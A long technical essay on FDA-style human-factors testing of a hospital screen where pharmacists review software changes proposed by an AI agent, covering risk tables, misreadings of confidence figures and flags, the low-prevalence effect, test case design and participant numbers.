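The label in row 4 is the weakest of these measures. In its 2024 draft, the FDA ranks safe design first, protective features in the product second, and information for the user last. A label also works only if people read and remember it, so the team has particular reason to test that row.

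All four rows assume that the system is working normally. In its 2025 draft on AI devices, the FDA repeats an older instruction to identify hazards in "both normal and fault conditions". If the flagging software crashed but the review screen kept running, every change would appear without a flag. A missing flag would provide no information, and the chance that an unflagged change was harmful would be 2%, nearly five times the usual 0.4%. A pharmacist who had learned the correct meaning of a missing flag would be misled by it, so the table needs a row for this fault.

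In the same draft, a device's users include the administrators who decide how to deploy it. A hospital administrator may be able to set the threshold at which the system flags a change. If the administrator raises it to reduce false alarms, the system will flag fewer harmful changes, and the pharmacist may not know that the threshold is different. This case deserves its own row, with the administrator as the user.

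### Which tasks are critical

A device task is critical only if an error could cause serious harm, which the FDA's 2022 draft of the submission guidance defined as death or serious injury. A serious injury is one that threatens life, does permanent damage, or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage. The error in each of the four rows could cause such an injury, so all four tasks are critical.

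Unfortunately, this reasoning makes almost every task on the pharmacist's list critical. The harm from a misread glucose meter follows fairly directly from the reading, but the harm from a misread confidence percentage depends on what the change does. The pharmacist performs the same tasks for every change, so one dangerous change in the queue makes them critical.

The team can make the table more useful by splitting tasks by the kind of change. "Interpret the percentage for a change to doses, units or warnings" would be critical, while "interpret the percentage for a change to menu wording" usually would not. The team needs to split tasks carefully, because a spelling "correction" that turned hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, into hydralazine, a blood-pressure drug, would belong with the dangerous changes even though it altered only a few letters.

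Rejecting a sound change can also be critical if the change would have corrected a dangerous fault. If a table covered only wrongly accepted changes, designers would be more likely to add warnings without considering how many useful corrections those warnings would block.

### Severity and probability

Medical device standards define risk as a combination of how likely harm is and how severe it would be. Because the probability of a use error is so hard to determine, the FDA relies mainly on severity for these errors, and the table it recommends has a column for severity but none for probability.

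Multiplying severity by probability could also hide serious dangers when the probability is a guess. Suppose a team rates each from 1 to 5. A fatal misreading that the team considers almost impossible would score 5 × 1 = 5, while a nuisance that occurs every day would score 2 × 5 = 10. If the team underestimated how often people make the fatal misreading, it would have put the wrong problem first.

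The case for considering probability is stronger for misreadings than for most physical errors, because misreadings can be very common and are usually harmless one at a time. A pharmacist who takes a missing flag as clearance will be wrong about the safety of only 4 in 935 unflagged changes. But the misreading affects every change they review. If each unflagged change has the same chance q of being harmful, the chance of meeting at least one harmful change among n of them is

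P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 4 ÷ 935, the chance of at least one harmful change is about 35% after 100 unflagged changes and 88% after 500. A careful pharmacist might miss a harmful change, but one who has stopped reading the altered lines will almost certainly miss it.

In its 2024 draft, the FDA partly addresses this by asking manufacturers to consider repeated errors, since a mistake that does little harm once may do more if the user keeps making it. It defines a repeated error as the same error on later uses of the product. For example, if a patient repeatedly injects too little of a drug, the shortfalls add up in one person. The pharmacist's misreadings don't add up in this way, because each is a separate chance of harm, possibly to a different person.

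Severity also cannot help the team decide which of its four critical tasks deserves the most attention. For this, it can split the probability into a part that is easy to find and a part that is hard:

harmful changes accepted because of an error = harmful changes that give the error a chance to occur × share of them accepted because of it

The first factor comes from the system's records. Of every 1,000 changes, 20 are harmful. Of these, 16 carry a flag that the pharmacist could miss or dismiss, and 4 carry no flag, so the pharmacist could take its absence as clearance. All 20 have a percentage that the pharmacist could mistake for a measure of safety.

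The second factor depends on people, and the FDA is right that it is hard to determine in advance, but rough figures still help. If the pharmacist overlooked 5% of flags and accepted those changes, fewer than one harmful change would get through. If the pharmacist dismissed correct flags as often as the Seoul emergency doctors overrode relevant alerts, eight or nine would get through. If the pharmacist took a missing flag to mean that a change was safe, at most four could get through. On these assumptions, the team should spend more of its design effort on reducing dismissed warnings than on the size of the icon.

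Such estimates are useful for deciding what to work on first, but not for removing a row from the table. The borrowed error rate may not apply to pharmacists, and the number of harmful changes will shift whenever the developers update the agent. The FDA's own terms are also in some tension. Its 2022 draft defined use-related risk as including probability, and in July 2026 FDA staff still said the purpose of the analysis was to estimate that risk. A team that adds a column for how often an error could cause harm would therefore be following the spirit of the method, as long as severity still determines which tasks are critical.

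### Misreadings that fall short of serious harm

Some misreadings would never make a task critical under the rule for devices. A pharmacist who believes that 96% means "probably wrong" might escalate dozens of sound changes a week. That would not seriously harm any patient, but the doctor and the engineer might start to expect false alarms and look less closely at the important escalations.

In its 2025 draft on AI devices, the FDA asks manufacturers to manage the risks of misunderstood, unclear or missing information, without limiting this to misunderstandings that could cause serious harm. It gives the example of a device that performs differently on different subtypes of a disease without the user being able to tell. The draft also recommends telling users about some limitations too minor to justify a formal warning. For example, a device's training data may have included only a few patients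 with a rare form of a disease, which a doctor would want to know if the device suggested that diagnosis.

Manufacturers of drugs and combination products already face a lower threshold. For them, according to the FDA's 2024 draft, a task is critical if an error could cause any harm, including compromised medical care. If that rule applied to the hospital's software, a change that delayed a painkiller by an hour would probably make a task critical. The lower threshold would capture more misreadings, but it would add tasks to the final test and leave less time for the dangerous ones.

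The rules for AI devices are still developing. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency's top priorities for fiscal year 2027 include completing the 2025 draft and drafting advice on generative AI. The agency has also published a discussion paper on generative AI devices. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the paper's idea of judging risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be.

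An agent that needs a pharmacist's approval is less independent than one that changes the software by itself. But if the pharmacist routinely takes a missing flag as clearance, the approval adds little protection, and the agent is in practice more independent than its design suggests. A manufacturer that relies on human review to place its device in a lower risk group should therefore have to show that reviewers understand what the device shows them.

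### What incident records show

Incident reports are one place to look for misreadings that have already caused harm. The FDA collects reports from manufacturers, hospitals and others in a public database called MAUDE. *More than algorithms* (Lyell, Wang and colleagues, 2023) analysed 266 of these reports about devices that use machine learning, from 2015 to 2021. It attributed 93% of the events to problems with the device and only 7% to problems with its use. The most common contributor, in 82% of events, was a problem with the data going into the device.

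Use problems were about four times as likely as device problems to cause actual harm. Since 16% of all events involved harm, these figures imply that roughly half of use problems harmed somebody, compared with about 13% of device problems.

The comparison depends on only about 19 use problems, and the way people report incidents may exaggerate the difference. Staff can report a failed scan or an error message before anyone gets hurt, but a misreading may come to light only after a patient has been harmed and somebody has investigated. If harmless misreadings rarely reach the database, misreadings will look more dangerous than they are.

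A later study, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025), covered 691 devices and found 489 adverse events across 36 of them: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. The other 655 devices had no reported events, but people may still have made errors when using them. The categories also don't show how users interpreted the output. A misreading might have contributed to an injury, but one that hurt nobody would usually go unreported if the software worked as designed.

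Few reports record how a user understood an output. If the switch to micrograms harmed a patient, the hospital might report that a software update changed a default unit, a patient received too little medicine, and staff reversed the update. A reader would probably classify this as a software problem and could not tell whether the pharmacist had taken 96% as a measure of safety, thought the missing flag meant clearance, or read the altered lines and failed to see the danger.

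Incident records can therefore add rows to the risk analysis, but a lack of reports is no reason to leave a row out. To get better evidence, the hospital could save exactly what the screen showed at each decision and ask the pharmacist on the same day to explain a random sample of decisions, including changes that seem to have gone well. If the hospital asks only after an accident, the pharmacist will know the outcome and may worry about blame, and both could affect what they remember of the 96%.

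## Setting up the final test with representative users

After the risk analysis, the team has a list of dangerous misreadings and a measure meant to prevent each one. The summative test shows whether those measures work. The FDA's 2016 guidance sets four conditions for this test. The participants must represent the intended users and perform all the critical tasks, the interface must be the final design, and the test conditions must be realistic enough to represent actual use. The last condition is hard to meet in a test of confidence signals, because harmful changes are rare in real work and people search differently when what they are looking for is rare.

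### Applying the four conditions

The final design of a review screen includes the wording of its labels, the position of the flag and the training course. It should also include the version of the agent that will go on sale, because an older version might attach different percentages to the same changes. Small differences in presentation can matter a great deal, so a manufacturer that tested one presentation and sold another would learn little about its product. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports experiments in which people missed 32% of cancers when computer-generated marks appeared in one way and 21% when they appeared in another.

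The critical tasks include rare ones if an error could cause serious harm. If there are too many for one session, the team can spread them over several. The FDA also expects the team to justify how many times each participant uses the device. One attempt is right for a public defibrillator, since a second wouldn't show how someone would use it in a real emergency. The pharmacist reviews changes all day, so a session has to be long enough for the team to see habits form.

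For the test to be realistic, participants should above all work without help. The user manual should be available if real users would have it, but the moderator shouldn't tell anyone to open it. If real users could phone a help line, participants may have one too, as long as the person answering is in another room and doesn't guide them through the tasks. Likewise, someone should play the doctor who receives escalations from the escalate button and answer as a busy doctor would, without hinting at which changes are dangerous.

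### Recruiting the participants

The FDA treats two groups of users as distinct if they do different tasks with the device, or if their characteristics would probably affect how they use it. Each distinct group needs its own participants, normally at least 15.

The hospital has at least three groups of users. Pharmacists review the changes, while doctors and software engineers receive the escalated ones and interpret the same percentages with different knowledge. If an administrator sets the threshold for flags, administrators are a fourth group, with a different task. Pharmacists may also differ by experience. Someone who has worked for a year with an overconfident version of the agent may still subtract ten points from every figure, which a newcomer will not do. If formative testing shows such a difference, the team should recruit enough pharmacists of both kinds.

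For devices sold in the United States, the agency normally expects participants who live there, because clinical practice, units of measurement and language differ between countries. People in different countries can also interpret percentages differently, as those in New York and the European cities did in the rain survey.

The manufacturer's employees should not take part, since they could bias the results. Somebody who helped build the agent already knows that 96% refers to whether a change works, so they can't show whether the screen makes that clear. The FDA allows an exception when all the users are necessarily employees, as with some specialised service staff. A hospital that built the review screen for its own pharmacists could use this exception, but it should still leave out anyone who worked on the design.

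### Training, delay and silence

Participants should receive the same training as real users, in the same format, or no training if most real users will get little or none. The FDA considers a test invalid if the training differs. Some time must pass between the training and the test, because people forget what they learn. A one-hour lunch break is sometimes enough, but a gap of a day or more is better when forgetting is a source of risk.

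Forgetting is a source of risk in the hospital. A pharmacist might take the course in January and not encounter a harmful unflagged change until March. By then, the pharmacist may remember that the system flags harmful changes but forget that it misses one in five. A test on the afternoon of the course would be too early to detect this.

Practice cases with answers also count as training, because they can teach people to correct for a misleading signal, as in the experiment with coloured dots. If real pharmacists rarely find out whether they were right, participants shouldn't either.

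During formative work, the moderator can ask pharmacists to think aloud as they review. This works well for catching misreadings, because the moderator hears "ninety-six, so that's safe" as the mistake happens. The FDA does not accept the technique in the final test, on the grounds that it doesn't reflect actual use. A pharmacist who has to comment on every change will probably look at every percentage, including those they would skip in ordinary work.

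The ban's drawback is that the moderator must find out afterwards what a participant was thinking an hour earlier. The moderator can make this easier by recording the screen and replaying particular decisions once the review is over.

### Observation, knowledge tasks and interviews

Suppose a participant accepts a spelling correction shown with 96% confidence, believing that the percentage measures safety. Observers record a correct decision, but the same belief would lead them to accept the dangerous rounding rule for children's doses. The FDA's method therefore combines observation with two other kinds of data.

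Observation is the best evidence of what people do. It can show that a participant pressed the wrong button or never scrolled down to the altered lines. Observers also record repeated attempts, signs of confusion, and close calls, such as when a participant accepts a flagged change and withdraws the approval a moment later. They should not count a quick decision as an error. The agency regards task time as a measure of success only where speed matters clinically, as with a defibrillator.

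For knowledge tasks, the FDA gives the example of a device that should not be used in an oxygen-rich room. Testers ask users about this restriction because the situation would be hard to stage and watching it would reveal little. Observation is also of little use for testing whether pharmacists understand what a missing flag means, since one who takes it as clearance and one who interprets it correctly may both glance at the screen and press "accept".

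The debriefing interview comes last and covers the participant's view of what happened. The interviewer first asks about the device as a whole ("What did you think of it?"), then about each critical task and every error or difficulty that the observers saw, and accepts all answers without judgement. The answers may conflict with the observations. Some participants make several errors, notice none of them and have no complaints. More often, according to the agency, participants make no errors on critical tasks but describe something confusing that could have caused one. A pharmacist might say, "I nearly missed the flag because it's the same grey as the menu", which would help the team trace root causes later.

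Interviews cannot replace observation, because people don't notice all their mistakes and may invent a sensible reason for a decision they hardly thought about. Any disagreement between the three kinds of data is also a finding.

### Three knowledge questions

The FDA asks for open-ended, neutrally worded questions. The team could ask the pharmacist these three, each with an example on the screen.

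| Question | Correct reading | Misreading |
|---|---|---|
| "Imagine 100 changes that all show 96%. What would you expect to happen with them?" | Most do what their descriptions promise, and between one and five do not | All 100 work; or 96 are safe and 4 are dangerous |
| "This change has a flag. What does the flag tell you?" | The system thinks the change may be harmful, but it may turn out to be harmless | The change is certainly harmful; or the flag means nothing |
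| "This change has no flag. What, if anything, can you conclude from that?" | Harm is less likely but still possible | The change is safe; or somebody has checked it |

The range in the top row comes from the 5% escalation threshold. Participants who expect five or fewer failures will make the same decisions about a change at 96%, even if every failure would be harmful. A participant who answers zero is wrong because they are treating the 96% as a guarantee. The team should grade a numerical answer about flags only if the screen or the training gives the number, since participants can't otherwise know it.

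When an answer is vague, the moderator can ask, "What makes you say that?" The moderator should not ask, "You know that an unflagged change can still be harmful, don't you?" because nearly everyone would say yes, including people who had believed the opposite. "How dangerous is this flagged change?" is also leading, though less obviously, because it assumes the change is dangerous.

All three questions should come after the simulated review, because a participant who has just heard the question about missing flags will read the next unflagged change more carefully than usual.

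### Choosing the cases

A test in which the AI is always right would make almost any display look good. In an experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants sorted images by their proportions of dark and light cells. A simulated AI gave wrong advice on one type of image. Two groups with AI help misclassified 32% and 35% of those images, compared with 4% for people without help. On every other type, the groups with AI help misclassified at most 5% of images. Without the wrong advice, the researchers would have seen hardly any harm from the AI.

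The hospital's set of cases should therefore include changes that failed despite high confidence and changes that worked despite lower confidence, as well as the more usual cases where confidence matched the outcome. If every change at 96% worked and every change at 80% failed, nobody could distinguish a pharmacist who understood the percentages from one who took 96% to mean the change would work and 80% to mean it would fail. For the same reason, the set needs harmful changes that weren't flagged and harmless ones that were. False alarms can also cause harm themselves, and *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* discusses evidence that a false mark on an image may lead people to stop searching too early.

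The team can separate confidence from correctness only to a limited extent. If half of the changes with 96% confidence failed, the signal would be inaccurate, and a participant who interpreted it correctly would misjudge how often those changes fail. The following set of 50 changes avoids this problem.

| Kind of change | Number | Confidence | Flag | Example | Correct action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
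| Ordinary change | 32 | 96% | No | Corrects the spelling of a drug name | Accept |
| Hesitant success | 5 | 80% | No | Moves a search box, as described | Accept |
| Harmless failure | 3 | One at 96%, two at 80% | No | Should sort a list of wards but leaves one out of order | Accept, or reject if the participant spots the fault |
| Harmful confident error | 1 | 96% | No | Copies allergies to a new screen but omits penicillin | Escalate or reject |
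| Harmful change that works | 1 | 96% | No | Switches a dose field from milligrams to micrograms | Escalate or reject |
| Correct flag | 2 | One at 96%, one at 80% | Yes | Raises the dose that triggers an overdose warning | Escalate or reject |
| False alarm | 6 | Four at 96%, two at 80% | Yes | Rewords the heading of an overdose warning | Accept or escalate |

Of the 40 changes at 96%, 38 work (95%). Of the ten at 80%, eight work (80%) and the two failures are harmless. Two of the eight flagged changes are harmful (one in four), the same rate as in the hospital. The percentages and flags therefore mean nearly the same in the test as in real work.

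Unflagged changes are harmful more often in the test (2 of 42, or 4.8%) than in the hospital (0.4%). The test rate is still just below the threshold for escalation, so a participant is right to accept an unflagged change that looks unremarkable. A third unflagged harmful change would push the rate above the threshold, and escalating everything would then be correct.

The set allows either acceptance or escalation for false alarms, because a careful reader may see from the altered lines that the change is harmless. Rejecting a false alarm outright counts as under-reliance. One of the correct flags should appear early and the other after the last false alarm, to detect alert fatigue.

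The team can also show all participants the same change, with a confidence figure of 96% for half of them and 80% for the others. Since the altered lines are identical, a clear difference between the two groups' responses would show the influence of the figure.

Pharmacists outside the test should check beforehand that somebody with their training could recognise each harmful change. But the test should keep some of the cases on which they disagree, because a set without difficult changes would make the review screen look more effective than it is. The FDA's 2025 draft on AI devices describes a similar bias in tests of the AI alone. Software that discards "low-quality" images may be discarding difficult ones, which makes the device look more accurate than it is.

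### How rarity affects what people find

In the hospital, 2% of changes are harmful. A session of 50 changes drawn at random would contain one harmful change on average, and 36% of sessions would contain none (0.98⁵⁰ = 0.36). Giving each participant exactly one harmful change would not be enough to test several misreadings, so the sample set contains four, which raises the share of harmful changes to 8%.

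Raising that share changes how people search. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In the first experiment on it, by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when 50% of displays contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

The effect also seems to occur among experts at work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours.

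| | Real work, about 1% cancer | Laboratory, 50% cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases reported as abnormal | 20% | 27% |

The radiologists missed 15 cancers in real work, and all six laboratory readers found seven of those. If the same miss rates applied to the hospital's 20 harmful changes, a test with many harmful changes would predict two or three misses, but real work would produce six.

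The two settings differed in more than rarity. The laboratory readers knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, which would not explain why they found more cancers. But readers with no other duties may concentrate better, so the setting could account for some of the additional cancers they found.

The formulas from signal detection theory give a d′ of 1.4 and a c of 0.2 for real work, and a d′ of 1.8 and a c of −0.3 for the laboratory. In real work, the radiologists were therefore more reluctant to report a cancer (higher c) and also seem to have been worse at recognising one (lower d′).

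Other research provides stronger evidence for the reluctance than for the loss of ability. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a rare target (1% to 30% of displays) and a common one (40% to 60%). When targets were rare, people's criterion moved towards "no target" by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. The true shift may be somewhat smaller, because the largest effects came from small studies, which can indicate that weaker results went unpublished.

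Reluctance can make people demand more evidence before they call something a target, or give up the search sooner. A reluctant pharmacist might notice the switch to micrograms and decide it is probably fine, or might stop reading before reaching that line. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in the title of their paper, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They compared people searching for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of displays. If they are right, a short, lively test session will miss much of the problem because it gives people's minds little time to wander.

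Caruso and colleagues found that the shift was about one standard deviation larger when people learned after every display whether they had been right. Nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was no target, so people presumably learn to expect none. Pharmacists seldom get such prompt feedback, so many laboratory studies may overstate the effect for their work.

The pharmacist's task also differs from looking for a shape in a picture. People who sort items into categories without feedback may do the opposite and widen a category as its members become rare. Pharmacists who hardly ever saw a dangerous change might start to escalate trivial ones. A test with many harmful changes could therefore underestimate either missed changes or needless escalations, and the team can find out which only by testing with a realistic share of harmful changes.

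A modest increase in harmful changes should distort behaviour less than a large one. Across the studies that Caruso and colleagues pooled, the shift in behaviour grew by about 0.05 standard deviations for each percentage point of difference in how common the targets were. At that rate, going from 8% to 2% would shift behaviour by about 0.3 standard deviations, a small part of the shift between 50% and 2%. This estimate is rough because it comes from comparing different studies.

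### Longer sessions, planted cases or separate blocks

The simplest remedy is to keep the natural 2% share of harmful changes and test for longer. At one minute per change, 250 changes take over four hours and include five harmful ones, only one of them unflagged. A participant would need several days to see enough unflagged harmful changes for a thorough test. Long sessions do have the advantage that boredom and fatigue can develop, as they would at work.

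The team can avoid the artificial setting by planting known harmful changes in the real queue, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms. The researchers invented patient names and records, kept the planted cases out of official reports, and revealed a case only when a radiologist tried to file a final abnormal report on it. None of the radiologists reported recognising a planted case. They had all agreed in advance to take part, and the hospital's pharmacists should have the same choice. The software must stop a planted change from taking effect, whichever button the pharmacist presses.

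Airport software already routinely inserts images of guns or explosives into X-ray pictures of real bags, and a screener who spots one is told immediately that it was a test. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether planted targets also help people find real ones. In one experiment, 32 students searched for a T or an O among similar letters. They found 68.0% of the rare targets in ordinary blocks and 75.6% in blocks with extra planted targets followed by feedback.

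In another experiment, some participants were given planted targets of only one kind, such as Ts, and got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking suggested that planted targets mainly drew people's gaze towards similar shapes. Likewise, if the hospital planted only altered overdose warnings, its pharmacists might get better at spotting those but not changed units. A team that wants to measure performance should therefore plant few cases, vary them and give no feedback.

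If cases are planted, the moderator also can't interview the pharmacist straight after a decision without revealing the plant. The system also has to be in use already, whereas the summative test is supposed to happen before sale. The FDA allows testing in actual use when simulation is inadequate, but only after a simulated test has given some assurance that the device is safe. It warns that participants in clinical studies generally get different training and closer supervision than ordinary users. For complex AI devices, the FDA's 2025 draft mentions a clinical feasibility study that records how users interpreted the outputs and what they did next. Such a study could include planted changes.

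A review screen would seem to have very attentive users if the test added many harmful changes and warned participants about them. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tried this approach with simulated images. They compared the usual system, in which two people read every image, with one in which a single person read each image along with many extra images that all contained a target. The additions raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%, and participants knew why. In the first experiment, participants spent an average of 22.8 seconds before answering "no target" with the extra images, compared with 13.5 seconds under the usual system. In the second, which used more realistic images, the additions led participants to find more targets but also raise more false alarms, and they were not convincingly better at telling images with a target from those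 without.

Separate blocks keep the rare and common conditions apart. Wolfe and colleagues showed people 1,000 X-ray images of luggage, 2% of which contained a weapon, and interspersed ten blocks of 40 images, half of which contained one. Chen and Howe report that people received feedback only in the short blocks, and afterwards missed rare weapons no more often than common ones. Wolfe's group also tried six other remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs, but only the short blocks with feedback raised detection, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. The short blocks also increased false alarms.

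In a usability test, a block with many targets would influence how participants review the next few dozen cases, so the hospital's team should start with the realistic block. That block could have 100 changes, including one flagged and one unflagged harmful change. After a break, participants could review the sample set of 50 and then answer the knowledge questions. At a minute per change, the two blocks take two and a half hours.

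If most participants miss the harmful changes in the long block but catch similar ones in the sample set, they can evidently recognise such changes, and the most likely problem is that they stop looking for them when harm is rare. If they miss them in both blocks, the cause is probably the display or gaps in their knowledge. Participants could also do better on the sample set because of practice, since it always comes later. The team could check this in formative testing by giving some pharmacists two realistic blocks in a row.

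This arrangement seems best before the system is sold, because it includes a realistic share of harmful changes and still leaves time to ask about every error. Planted cases are the better check once the system is in use.

### Time pressure, interruptions and workload

The FDA wants the simulation to include any feature of the workplace that might affect how people use the interface, such as distractions and multitasking. In its 2025 draft, the agency adds that users have more trouble interpreting an AI's output when they must act urgently. The team should find out what the pharmacist's day is like before deciding what to simulate. If pharmacists review 40 changes an hour and answer the phone every ten minutes, test participants should work at the same pace and take calls as often.

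Interruptions are most informative when the team chooses their timing. For example, the phone could ring just after the participant opens a flagged change that raises an overdose threshold. After the call, a participant who relies on memory may press "accept" without looking at the flag again. If half the participants get the call during this change and the other half during a harmless one, the team can compare how the two groups handle the flagged change.

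A visible queue, such as "38 changes waiting", adds workload and gives participants a reason to hurry that they wouldn't have if they saw one change at a time. Unless the hospital does something similar, the team should avoid paying participants by the number of changes they finish, because this would reward hasty approval.

The combined effect of time pressure and rarity is unclear. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference in the size of the prevalence effect between studies with and without time limits, although studies with strict limits often used simpler displays, which may have hidden a difference. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* describes the combination of speed, accuracy and stress as underexplored. It also notes that expectations formed from experience affect people's search differently from expectations formed from instructions.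 Telling participants that harmful changes are rare therefore can't replace showing them a long run of harmless ones.

The team cannot fully reproduce the pressure of real work. Participants know that no patient will get the wrong dose, so some may approve a doubtful change that they would have escalated at work. Others will be more careful than usual because somebody is watching. In the debriefing interview, the team should therefore ask participants how the session differed from an ordinary shift and what they would have done differently on one.

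## How many participants are needed and what a pass shows

Each extra pharmacist is expensive to test because the review session takes two and a half hours and is followed by an interview, so a manufacturer will want to know how few it can test. The FDA's minimum is 15 from each distinct group of users. Fifteen people will expose most of the common misreadings, but they are far too few to show that a misreading is rare.

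### Where the number 15 comes from

The figure is based on one experiment. Faulkner (2003), in *Beyond the five-user assumption*, examined the widespread belief that five participants are enough for a usability test. Sixty people with varying computer experience used software for filling in weekly timesheets. Faulkner then drew random sets from the 60 and calculated the share of all known problems that each set had encountered. The FDA's 2016 guidance gives the results for 100 sets of each size.

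| Participants in the set | Known problems found by the worst set | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 86% |
| 10 | 82% | 95% |
| 15 | 90% | 97% |
| 20 | 95% | 98% |
| 30 | 97% | 99% |

A team that tests five people will usually find most of the problems, but an unlucky one will miss nearly half. The worst case is much better with 15 people, and doubling that to 30 raises the average share of problems found by less than two percentage points.

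The percentages refer to known problems, meaning those that at least one of the 60 people encountered. A problem that affects one user in 100 has a 55% chance of affecting none of the 60 (0.99⁶⁰ = 0.55), in which case the total would not include it. *Estimating the number of usability problems affecting medical devices* notes that nobody knows the total in advance, so a team has to estimate how complete its list is. A list on which most problems turned up with only one participant is one warning sign, because similar problems probably turned up with none.

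The FDA also says that formulas for the number of participants make three assumptions that are false in practice: that the chance of meeting a problem is known, that it is the same for everyone, and that meeting one problem has no effect on meeting another. In the hospital, for example, a pharmacist with a year's experience will make different mistakes from a newcomer, and one who never notices a flag can't misunderstand it. The FDA therefore calls 15 participants a practical minimum, adds that some types of device may need more, and encourages manufacturers to send it a draft test plan for comment. The August 2026 revision seems to have kept this advice, since Research Collective doesn't list sample size among the changes.

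### The chance of seeing an error at least once

Suppose a share p of users would make a certain error, and each of n participants gets one opportunity to make it. A single participant avoids it with probability 1 − p, and all n avoid it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. So

P(seen at least once) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Users affected | 5 participants | 15 participants | 30 participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 14% | 26% |
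| 5% | 23% | 54% | 79% |
| 10% | 41% | 79% | 96% |
| 20% | 67% | 96% | 99.9% |

The IEC uses the same reasoning in a technical report that accompanies its usability standard. According to *Usability Validation of an Integrated Hemodynamic and Pulmonary Monitoring System*, the report recommends at least 15 participants for a summative test because 15 people have a 91% chance of revealing a fault that affects 15% of users. *Enhancing the Usability of Patient Monitoring Devices in Intensive Care Units* cites the report's figures for a fault that affects 25% of users: five people have a 76% chance of revealing it, and 15 people have a 99% chance.

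These examples concern fairly common misreadings. Almost half of all tests with 15 people will miss a rarer one that affects one pharmacist in 20. If 2,000 pharmacists use the product, about 100 of them will make this mistake.

The team is also less likely to see every misreading when there are several to find. If four misreadings each affect 10% of users independently, a team that tests 15 people will see all four only 40% of the time (0.79⁴). And n counts only the participants who reach the step in question. If five of the 15 never notice the flag, only the other ten can show whether people understand it, and the chance of seeing a misunderstanding that affects 10% falls from 79% to 65%.

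Putting an average into the formula overestimates the share of misreadings the test will reveal. If half the possible misreadings affect 5% of users and the other half affect 35%, the average is 20%, for which the table gives 96%. But the test would reveal nearly all of the common misreadings and 54% of the rare ones, or about 77% overall.

### What zero errors prove

Suppose that 15 pharmacists take the test and none of them treats a missing flag as clearance. The team can't conclude that nobody would. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result, it can ask at what rate a run of 15 correct readings would happen only 5% of the time:

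(1 − p)¹⁵ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/15) = 18%

If 15 pharmacists are tested and none makes an error, the true error rate could still be almost one in five, the 95% upper limit. With 30 error-free participants the limit is 9.5%. It drops below 5% at 59 participants and below 1% at 299. For n error-free participants, the limit is roughly 3 ÷ n. These are one-sided limits, which suit a team that only wants to know how high the error rate could be. If the team uses the upper end of an ordinary two-sided 95% interval instead, the limit for 15 participants is 22%, and getting below 5% takes 72 error-free participants.

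Testing 59 people and requiring a perfect score would reject most good designs. An interface that misleads only 2% of users would get through 59 participants without an error just 30% of the time. Allowing one error while keeping the upper limit below 5% takes 93 participants, but the same interface would still pass only 44% of the time. The team has to choose the number of participants and permitted errors before the test. If it recruits more people whenever somebody makes an error, and stops when the limit is low enough, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

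### Whether the test should have a pass mark

The FDA's final test does not require the manufacturer to keep the error rate below any figure. The 2016 guidance calls the test "primarily a qualitative rather than a quantitative exercise". Observers record every use error to find its cause and the part of the interface involved. A device passes if the test shows no errors or problems that could cause serious harm and that a better design could remove or reduce. A device can therefore fail because of one error, or pass despite several if no practicable design change would help.

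There is a good argument against setting a pass mark. Suppose a product passed if no more than 10% of participants made a given error, and one pharmacist in 15 (7%) approved the rounding rule for children's doses because they took 96% to mean "safe". The manufacturer could sell the product despite having seen its screen mislead someone about a fatal risk, even if a clearer label would take only an afternoon to write. A pass mark also covers only errors that someone thought of beforehand, while much of the value of watching people comes from finding errors that nobody predicted. And a rate measured in a simulation may not hold at work. The radiologists who missed 12% of cancers in the laboratory missed 30% in their ordinary reading.

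The argument for measuring a rate is that a hospital's claim to be safe depends on how many harmful changes its overseers miss. The maker of a glucose meter can hope for a display that hardly anyone misreads, but a pharmacist who reviews an AI agent's work will always miss some harmful changes. Suppose the hospital tells its board that human review reduces the harmful changes that take effect from 20 in every 1,000 to no more than 4. That is true only if pharmacists catch at least 80% of them. If they catch 90%, two get through, and if they catch half, ten do. After a purely qualitative test, the hospital could have repaired every known design fault and still not know what share of harmful changes its pharmacists catch.

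The FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI devices distinguishes performance validation, which produces statistics on how well a device performs, from human factors validation, which examines how people use it in context. When a person makes the final decision, the FDA may want statistics on how the person and the device perform together. In the draft, the FDA also asks for success criteria fixed in advance and a sample large enough to test them. It generally does not accept a conclusion based on a percentage that doesn't account for chance.

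The two positions conflict less than they seem to. The qualitative test is the better way to decide whether to change the screen, while a claim about how often people catch failures needs a measured rate. The gap between laboratory and work is a reason to measure carefully, but a hospital does not avoid the problem by declining to measure, because it then makes the same claim without a figure to support it.

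### A diagnostic test followed by a measured study

A manufacturer that needs both answers can get them in two stages. The first is the usual test with 15 people from each group, followed by interviews, fixes and retesting. The second measures a rate with more participants once the interface is final. If the manufacturer reversed the order, it could pay for a large study and learn that pharmacists catch only 70% of harmful changes, but not why they miss the rest.

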